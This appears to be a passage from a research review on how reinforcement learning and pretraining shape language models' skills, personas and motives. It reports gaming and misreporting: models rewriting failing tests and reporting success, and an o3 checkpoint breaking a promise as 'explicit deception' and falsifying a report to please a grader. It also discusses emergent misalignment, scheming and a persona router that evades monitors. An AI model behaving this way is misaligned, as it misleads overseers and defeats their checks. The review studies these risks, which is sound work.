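| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

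The models trained on F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly. But GRPO didn't teach either Qwen model to combine them, because the models never produced a complete solution for it to reward. Component skills are not enough for outcome-based training to produce a new strategy. With a hundred examples combining the two operations, both Qwen models occasionally succeeded, and GRPO then made those successes much more common.

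Gemma seemed to be an exception because it had also solved none of the test problems before training. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. Those few successes were evidently enough for training to build on, so a score of zero on a held-out test doesn't prove that a model has none.

The same reasoning helps explain the string-function experiment. The starting model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so GRPO had successes to reinforce. The strengthened skill then extended to longer combinations. Partial credit made it possible for the model to find complete solutions in DELTA, as did a teacher in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

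The component tests were less informative. Models trained on F and 300 combined examples almost never performed G correctly on its own, but they used it correctly inside some complete solutions. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that measuring component skills improves on predictions from the frequency of whole solutions. The regimes are a useful way to interpret results, but the evidence for them so far comes from toy problems and models with fewer than two billion parameters.

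### Rewarded problems that never improve

A model may fail to learn a problem even if it occasionally solves it during training. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) tracked hard mathematics problems, which the starting model solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model earned at least one reward on it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end.

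| Model | Learned | Rewarded but not learned | Never rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because the two groups of rewarded problems include only those that gave the same result in three separate runs. Roughly half of these never became reliable.

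The researchers tried several remedies on the smaller Qwen model. They replayed earlier successes so that every group contained exactly one, loosened the clipping rule and removed the KL penalty. They also drew 64 attempts per problem and fine-tuned the model on correct solutions from another source. The gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. Adding similar problems and easier sub-problems helped only slightly, and the improvement probably came from the model memorising the training problems.

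Many of the rewarded solutions to these problems were poorly reasoned. In one, the model had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region, but it treated the region as a square, calculated an area of 256, and multiplied by an eighth without justification to get the correct answer, 32. Rewarding such an attempt reinforces steps that will rarely work on other problems.

Chen and colleagues also compared the weight changes that different problems required. Changes that helped with an unlearnable problem had little in common with those that helped with other problems, so progress on the others did not carry over. The researchers attributed this to flaws in how the model represents the unlearnable problems. Further training on large amounts of text before reinforcement learning made the required changes more similar, but they did not show that it made the problems learnable.

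The 10% cutoff is arbitrary and the models were small, but the result suggests a refinement of Qu's account. If a problem's only successes are lucky answers, counting correct attempts will overestimate how much useful material is available for training.

### Learning from nothing

Some early game-playing systems began by imitating expert players, but others, including DeepMind's AlphaZero, started from random play and learned their strategies from rewards alone. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a study of whether grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero's chess. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

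AlphaZero had advantages that a language model attempting a hard proof lacks. Two players who move at random will still finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so there is something to reinforce from the start. A language model writing random tokens would almost never complete a proof. AlphaZero's opponent also improved along with it, which kept the games at a useful level of difficulty, while a fixed set of problems doesn't get harder as the model improves.

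Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, gave language models something closer to AlphaZero's second advantage. Their program generates new problems during training and favours kinds the model can solve sometimes but not reliably. It gives a problem a priority of zero if every attempt fails, and otherwise one minus the success rate. On a dice task, training with this method led to a score of 71.8, compared with 33.3 without it. The method still needs occasional successes, which in a language model usually depend on pretraining.

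### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

In October 2026, an AI system discovered something it could not have copied whole from its training text. A 3-SAT problem asks whether any setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting can take 2ⁿ checks. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains, for a general audience, the hypothesis that the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with n.

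Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis by giving an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, for example, quadrupling n would only double it. The algorithm also counts how many settings of the variables satisfy the conditions. An internal research version of Claude discovered the result, which has a formal version in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

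No earlier text contained this algorithm, so the model must have done more than repeat a known solution. The result also shows that limits found in small models do not necessarily apply to AI systems in general. But it does not show which part of the system's development made the discovery possible. The model may have combined published techniques (the paper cites 92 works), and its size, pretraining, reinforcement learning and the amount of search could all have contributed.

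Such results can take a very large amount of search. Anthropic's account of an earlier result, a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, describes 650 failed ideas. In a second session, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed to the 3-SAT algorithm, researchers would need to give the base model the same tools and amount of search.

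### New strategies and old aims

None of these experiments measured what goals a model had beyond its assigned task. A model can learn a new way to pursue the same goal. For example, the network that learned macros still contracted strings to a target letter, but in fewer steps.

Training can also combine harmless skills into an unwelcome strategy. If a base model can read a test file, edit a file and run the tests again, rewarding it for passing the tests could teach it to find the failing test, rewrite it and report success. This routine is short and nearly always earns the reward, so it would be much easier to learn than the string combinations that Qu's models failed to learn. Learning it would show that the rewards had produced a new strategy, but not that the model had acquired the aim of passing tests.

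## The case that training selects a character learned in pretraining

A person who rewrites a failing test to make it pass is probably careless or dishonest. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, predicts that rewarding a language model for such an act will make it more like the people who would do it, even in situations unrelated to tests. If they are right, training can change a model's aims considerably, but mainly by selecting among characters the model already learned from text.

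### Training examples as evidence about a character

In this account, pretraining gives the network a distribution over personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In a chat transcript, the network has to work out what kind of character "the Assistant" is. Post-training supplies evidence. Each reinforced response raises the weight of the candidates who would have given it and lowers the weight of those who would not:

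new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × chance that this persona would respond that way.

The table applies this rule to an invented example in which training reinforces code with a security flaw that nobody asked for.

| Kind of programmer | Share at the start | Chance of writing the flaw | Share after one example | Share after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 30% | almost 0% |
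| Careless | 9.9% | 20% | 67% | 9% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 80% | 3% | 91% |

Although one flaw mostly suggests carelessness, five in a row suggest malice, because even careless programmers usually avoid this flaw. Malice can therefore start out as a very unlikely explanation and still gain the most probability as flaws accumulate. This answers the objection that most insecure code on the internet comes from people who mean no harm.

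The rule overstates the effect of real training. It implies that thousands of such examples would make malice almost certain, but models fine-tuned on thousands of harmful examples typically give malicious answers less than half the time. The persona selection model therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Marks and colleagues think the claim that fine-tuning only conditions a predictor on evidence is too strong.

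Marks and colleagues do not claim that the general idea is new. Andreas's work on agent models is one of the earlier versions, and two pseudonymous essayists, janus in 2022 and nostalgebraist in 2025, developed related accounts of the characters that language models simulate. Marks and colleagues also accept that post-training can teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the network has to learn in post-training that the Assistant knows it.

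### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure Python code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. This experiment and Turner and colleagues' later ones with harmful advice used supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning.

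The persona selection model attributes the spread to the character that the insecure code implies. A critic could object that it would have explained the opposite result just as easily, since most bad code is written without malice. That objection is weaker against a related experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by stating that the United States had 38 states. The obvious link between the two behaviours is that a person from the nineteenth century would show both.

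Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that emergent misalignment can also arise from reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. They trained it on tasks in programming, health, law and car maintenance. A second language model graded the responses, rewarding inaccurate ones in some runs and accurate ones in others. Many of the models rewarded for inaccurate responses became misaligned on unrelated questions. In their chains of thought, these models sometimes described themselves as another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

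Because a grader's score carries much less information than a written example of bad advice, Wang and colleagues infer that the broader misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. They also found that the starting model mattered more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Under reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas safety training made little difference to GPT-4o under supervised fine-tuning. This fits the fact that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts.

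However, their grader rewarded bad answers, while developers normally try to reward good ones. The next section covers whether a model becomes misaligned when it finds its own way to cheat an ordinary test.

### A feature for toxic characters

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on part of the model's pretraining data, which gave them 2.1 million features, and compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, artificially raised each one in the original model, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making the text incoherent.

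The strongest of these ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. On ordinary pretraining text, it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm or satire. The misalignment was also easy to reverse, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had built new aims. A model misaligned by training on insecure code returned almost entirely to normal after 35 small training steps on secure code.

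*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned, depending on the model and subject. In one model, raising a single feature related to "uncensored" or "evil" personas made 62% of answers misaligned without any fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had strengthened almost never had this effect.

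They also searched a million web documents for the text that most activated the harmful features. Many of the top documents described villains, domination or coercive control. Yet fine-tuning on this human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment, even when the researchers paired each document with a suitable question. At most 4.6% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, and about a third of the answers in that run were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents made about 10% of the trained model's answers misaligned, with little loss of coherence.

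Vetter and colleagues suggest that the villain already exists in the model and that fine-tuning attaches it to the Assistant's role. A villainous reply to a user's question is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a stored document about a villain. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of the machine-written style, so the explanation remains a guess.

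### Directions for character traits

Chen and colleagues developed a simpler way to find traits inside a model, which they call persona vectors. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied random rewards.) The researcher prompts the model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to show its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal states:

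v = average state with the trait − average state with its opposite.

Adding a multiple of v while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting a multiple weakens it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a way to monitor and control character without retraining.

If post-training selects from existing characters, persona vectors should be present before post-training begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 17 pretraining checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Base models do not reliably follow instructions to adopt a character, so the researchers wrote descriptions for them to continue, such as one of a man named Alex who intends to cause harm. A usable vector for malice appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for humour took much longer to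 appear and was still weak at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from these early checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. They brought out the same traits as vectors from the end of pretraining, even though the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.3 (identical directions would give 1). Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the model after each stage of post-training to isolate the effect of RLVR. The vectors for malice and flattery steered the model less strongly after post-training, but most of that reduction came from preference training, and RLVR added only a little.

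Under the persona selection model, RLVR on mathematics should have only a small effect on the Assistant's morals. A kind tutor and a swindler would both give 9,716 as the product of 347 and 28, so rewarding that answer gives little evidence about which of them the Assistant is. The training favours competent and persistent characters, whatever their morals. This reasoning would not apply to a programming task where dishonest people pass the tests more often than honest ones.

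However, the steering results don't show which character a trained model plays without steering. They show only that it can still produce a malicious character when someone pushes its internal state in that direction.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion. A simple classifier could detect emotional content in a base model's internal state as accurately as in the instruction-tuned version's. The model had already learned to represent emotion in pretraining, and post-training rearranged that representation.

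### Where the Assistant sits among the characters

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tried to locate the Assistant among the other characters a model can play. They asked three open chat models to take on 275 roles, including consultant, pirate, ghost and hive mind, and recorded each model's average internal state in each role. They then subtracted the average of these states from the default Assistant's state and called the resulting direction the Assistant axis. Reviewers, tutors and consultants fall near the Assistant's end, and bards, hermits and ghosts fall towards the other.

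The researchers then applied the axis to the base versions of two such models. They gave each base model an opening such as "My job is to" and let it continue 400 times at each steering strength. When they steered towards the Assistant's end of the axis, the continuations described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. Since the base models had no post-training, they must have learned these helpful human types from text. Much of the Assistant's character apparently came from these types, with its identity as an AI added only later.

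This study involved no new training. The chat models had already gone through several kinds of post-training, so the results can't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

The models also drifted from the Assistant character fairly easily. Conversations about coding kept them close to it, but discussions with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time when prompts assigned them a harmful persona, and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when they were asked the same kinds of questions without one. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its usual character. If so, the character that training selects may not appear in every later situation.

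### Changing the characters in the training text

All these studies examined models that had already been pretrained. A stronger test is to change the characters in the pretraining text and see whether the assistant changes too. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on text that differed in its discussion of AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one version's documents, AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved badly.

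The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, but not those in a second set, which came from textbooks.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choice, covered situations | Harmful choice, textbook questions |
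|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect even in situations they did not cover. Both models received the same fine-tuning and preference training, and a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The model trained on good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

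Other results fit the persona selection model less well. After post-training, the model pretrained on extra stories of bad AI behaviour made fewer harmful choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. The good examples also failed to protect a model against emergent misalignment. The post-training did not include RLVR, so the experiment does not show whether good characters would persist through it. The test also had models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting on a real task.

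In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the desired character during pretraining. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents, and each reflection commented on its document according to a written set of values. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the model to answer users in the same voice. The 3-billion-parameter model followed the values more closely and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. These benefits shrank when the fine-tuning answers did not match the character from pretraining.

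The two projects' results differ on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples in the last tenth of pretraining. Minder and colleagues found that late reflections made the model better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards but did not improve its choices in moral dilemmas, possibly because the dilemmas resembled the training text less than Tice and colleagues' questions did. Neither project used reinforcement learning, but both make it more plausible that developers can influence what later training has to select from.

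### How much of the behaviour characters explain

Marks and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that characters from pretraining explain a great deal of a model's behaviour at present.

One reason, mentioned in the opening section, is that post-training may teach little that is new. Marks and colleagues expect this reason to weaken as training grows. The repeated-sampling results partly support the claim that little is new, but Marks and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed. They note that Donoway and colleagues trained small models on difficult chess puzzles, and that the models seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

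Reusing a character is also a simple way to do well in post-training. A network that can already simulate thousands of people pursuing different aims has flexible machinery for goal-directed behaviour. Post-training mostly trains it to act as a knowledgeable, helpful person would, so adjusting that machinery should be easier than building a new kind of agent. Marks and colleagues compare this with evolution, which made wings, flippers and hands from the same forelimb bones.

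This argument would still hold if training increased greatly, as long as a human-like character could still earn the reward. It would be weaker if developers trained models to do things no person does, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. The comparison with forelimbs also allows for large changes, since a whale's flipper has the same bones as a human hand but cannot pick anything up. Similarly, training could give a human-like Assistant aims that no one in the training text had, without ever replacing it with something else.

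How much a model learns is therefore only loosely related to how well a character explains its behavior. Learning one small rule that no character would follow could weaken that explanation more than learning a great deal of new mathematics.

Marks and colleagues report that the persona selection model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, although developers scaled up post-training substantially that year. This is useful testimony from people who work closely with such models, but they offer no measurements to support their impression, and it does not cover the larger training runs that came later.

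### A coin that lands on the preferred side

Marks and colleagues also describe a result that is hard to explain if the model only simulates characters. They wrote a message from a user who would flip a coin to choose the model's task: heads for working out the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, tails for writing a program to calculate how best to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result of the flip, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it.

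The next word was part of the user's turn, so a model that only predicted text should have treated the coin as roughly fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions, which combined five tasks it preferred with five it disliked and swapped which side of the coin led to which task, it generally favoured the result that led to the preferred task. Its base model gave the two results nearly equal probabilities.

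Post-training had evidently changed more than what the Assistant says. The network might have acquired preferences, the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the network writes, or the network might have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which explanation is right. Safety training might also have made the network avoid any text leading towards serious harm, whoever is speaking. Repeating the test with two harmless tasks, one of which the model likes less, would help to rule that out. The experiment compared a base model with a fully trained one, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the change.

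The evidence from inside the models may overstate the importance of characters. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will mostly find the old ones. Wang and colleagues' method favored old features because they trained their autoencoder on pretraining data. It could show that an old feature had become more active, but it was poorly suited to finding one that fine-tuning had created. Other comparisons of base and chat models have found some new features, though Minder and others estimated in an earlier study that these made up under 1% of the total. Many of the new features relate to refusals or chat formatting.

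### A rule for switching characters

A model as a whole could pursue an aim that none of its characters has, even if every sentence it writes comes from a recognisable character. Marks and colleagues call this the router view. It lies between the view that the network is a neutral simulator and the view that it is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask.

Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for keeping users in conversation. The network might learn several friendly characters, such as one who wants to talk about football and another who wants to talk about films, along with a rule that switches characters when it estimates that the user is getting bored. None of the characters is trying to hold the user's attention, but the switching rule helps earn the developer's reward.

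A router could deceive people even if every character it picked was honest. In another of their examples, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Training rewards the network for answering questions well and for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know, so a monitor that looked for internal signs of a character lying might find nothing.

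Marks and colleagues expect such a rule to be simple, closely tied to what training rewarded and unlikely to work well in very different situations. That is reasonable for a rule that only detects boredom, but the rule may not stay simple if developers train a model for a long time on varied tasks, since choosing characters better would keep earning more reward. In programming, for instance, a network might learn to play a careful engineer while the tests are passing and a corner-cutter once they have failed several times. Both are ordinary human types, but switching between them would serve the aim of passing the tests more reliably than playing only one.

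### The villains in the repertoire

According to the persona selection model, a trained model's goals are still ones it learned by imitation, which supports part of the hopeful argument from the start of this report. But training selects characters that fit the rewarded behaviour, and their other traits come with them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, rewarding bad advice strengthened characters who were malicious in other ways too. A flawed test could therefore encourage dishonesty beyond the test itself, if passing it is typical of dishonest people. For the same reason, rewarding honest work on one task could encourage honesty on others.

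The characters learned in pretraining also include some with goals that no real person has. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model fill in the goal. It wrote "making paperclips", the standard goal of a runaway AI in stories and essays. They think it is extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. The model most likely learned it from what people have written about what an AI might want.

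## Whether training on outcomes makes models pursue the reward

When a model passes every test, we can't tell from that alone whether it is pursuing a working program or a high score. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is an obvious candidate for an aim that outcome-based training might produce, because every update depends on the reward.

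*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. A model could learn a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests without ever considering the grader, while a reward-seeking model could behave perfectly as long as it believed the grader rewarded good behaviour.

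### Reward as a shaper of habits

Rewarding a model changes it but does not necessarily make it pursue the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner imagines a person who trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and its arm movements, so the update strengthens the computations that lead to tidying. The button has played no part in the robot's decisions. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has little reason to take control of the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

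Turner disputes the common objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours an agent that heads for red objects as much as one that wants reward.

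Turner's claim is about reward-seeking in a strict sense, in which an agent reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. The essay allows for weaker, secondary desires for reward and describes how a strong one could form. If an agent already thinks about reward when it decides what to do, and those decisions succeed, training will strengthen that way of deciding.

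A robot that starts from random weights is unlikely to reason about a grader. But a language model has read about exams, bonuses and the training of AI systems before it receives its first reward, so some of its early attempts may already include such reasoning. Turner noted that pretraining would change the starting point in ways the essay had not analysed.

### Which motives training favours

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the behaviour that earns reward and ask which motives would produce it. In their account, a pattern of thought gains influence when it leads to acts that training reinforces. They consider a coding model whose reward combines the number of tests passed with another network's rating. Three kinds of motive could all earn the highest possible reward:

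| Motive | Why it earns reward during training | Likely behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The model aims for the reward itself | It keeps doing whatever it thinks a grader would reward |
| Scheming | The model has a long-term goal and needs influence after training to reach it | It tries to gain power for that goal |
| A patchwork of narrower motives | Each motive suits some of the training tasks | It depends on the motives, and may resemble behaviour in training |

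Developers' intended motives are missing from the table because real rewards have flaws. If a faulty test rejects a correct program, a model motivated to follow its instructions will sometimes earn less reward than one motivated to pass the test. Intended motives can still survive, since no real training run finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that many current models finish training without using tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. These models' behaviour therefore stays closer to what they learned in pretraining.

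The two essays emphasise different effects of further training. Turner expects an agent to acquire aims connected with its tasks, such as putting rubbish away, before it could acquire a primary aim for reward, and he expects those earlier aims to be hard to replace. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of imitation to shrink as training optimises behaviour harder. They don't predict that reward-seeking in particular will become dominant, but they think varied training favours general motives over a patchwork of specific ones, because a model has no habit suited to a new task, while a general aim for reward still applies. Turner makes a similar point about a broad mixture of tasks.

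*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this argument into a toy model. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about the grader, s the average reward of those attempts, and l the average reward of the others. The expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × l.

Suppose a model reasons about the grader in a fraction p of its attempts, and that these attempts earn an average reward of s while the others earn l. Slightly increasing the log-odds of p raises the expected reward in proportion to p(1 − p)(s − l), and slightly increasing the log-odds of l raises it in proportion to (1 − p) × l(1 − l). In an invented example where p is 1%, s is 0.5 and l is 0.4, the first value is about 0.001 and the second is about 0.24. If reward-seeking and ordinary skill are equally easy to learn, ordinary skill then improves about 240 times as fast, and the other attempts will probably earn as much as the reward-seeking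 ones before reward-seeking spreads.

Training on 240 kinds of task could change whether reward-seeking prevails. If reasoning about the grader carries over perfectly between tasks and ordinary skills don't carry over at all, the pushes towards reward-seeking add up across tasks until they match the push on each separate skill. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more kinds of task are needed for it to prevail. This result assumes that reasoning about the grader helps on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. Both assumptions need testing on real models, because much of what models learn about programming also transfers well.

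### Why the test needs two opposed beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a feature of Python code that makes no difference to whether the code works, such as single or double quotation marks.
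2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use double quotation marks.

The grader gap is the rate at which the model uses double quotation marks in the copy where the grader prefers them, minus the rate in the copy where leadership prefers them. With rates of 70% and 30%, for example, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that tends to use double quotation marks whoever prefers them would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that follows leadership's preference would have a negative gap.

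The researchers trained each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, including news articles, company memos and training manuals. The documents described what the grader and leadership preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers also tested users' preferences and the requirements of a fictional European law, which they expected to matter little. They measured two other choices of coding style besides quotation marks.

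Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may disbelieve the statement or realise it is being tested. In one of the researchers' examples, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. In such cases, a reward-seeking model would look like one that serves its users.

The two preferences within each copy must conflict because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. Højmark and colleagues first tried teaching only one preference at a time. When a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, it concluded that leadership must support the law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model disposed to help its users might write what the grader rewards because it assumes that users want the same thing. Documents stating that users want the opposite rule out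 that explanation.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had fine-tuned one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps always favoured the party it had learned to please. For instance, when the grader and users disagreed about one style feature, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

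The check worked less well for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users on three of the four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training moved it towards users without fully reversing that preference. The check is also easier than the real problem. The researchers acknowledge that a small amount of fine-tuning may produce a shallow pattern unlike a tendency formed over a long training run.

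### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader disagreed with users, leadership or the law. When the disagreement did not involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, which should have increased the other gaps too. The researchers examined several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the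 trend.

The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involved a promise. It was smaller, and sometimes uncertain, on real programming exercises and moral dilemmas. The model may have been less likely to seek reward on those tasks, or less likely to recall what it had learned from the documents.

A model gives up nothing by choosing one quotation mark over another, so these results could reflect a weak preference that matters only when the options are otherwise equal. The researchers therefore repeated the test with honesty. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. After promising a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, the model then faced a programming task that it could complete only with that tool.

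| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint. A similar difference appeared in a task where the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying a regulatory report.

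The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, so fine-tuning did not make it dishonest. The opposite belief changed its behavior much more, making it keep its promise 91% of the time. If the model had just learned to care about finishing tasks, as Turner's argument might suggest, its beliefs about the grader should have made much less difference.

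In a hand-picked example, the late checkpoint recalled leadership's rule about honesty and reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its promise. It called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out. The example shows that the model sometimes understood the conflict, but not how often it reasoned this way.

This is the most direct evidence so far that outcome-based training can change a disposition, but it has several limits:

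- It comes from a single training run, before the safety training that a released model would receive.
- The tasks were mostly short pieces of coding, so they reveal little about ordinary conversation or work that takes days.
- Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the model in other ways.
- Each rate comes from one fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier procedure, the rates differed by up to six points, which is far less than the 78-point gap.

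The test also cannot show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to another aim. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would follow the grader, and so would a model that expected approval to protect a different goal from further training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an experiment that could help, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for harmful or useless behaviour, and the model knows that accepting might lead them to retrain it. A model that wanted reward would accept, while a model that wanted to keep its influence would have a reason to refuse.

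These results do not refute Turner's original claim, because nobody offered the o3 checkpoints a choice between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting reward. They do show that a model can give great weight to the grader's preferences, which is enough to cause problems when those preferences differ from the developer's.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

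Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models on programming tasks with flawed tests, and both learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues found that the average grader gap on one style feature had risen after this training, from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Because the documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, the increase suggests that learning to cheat made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general.

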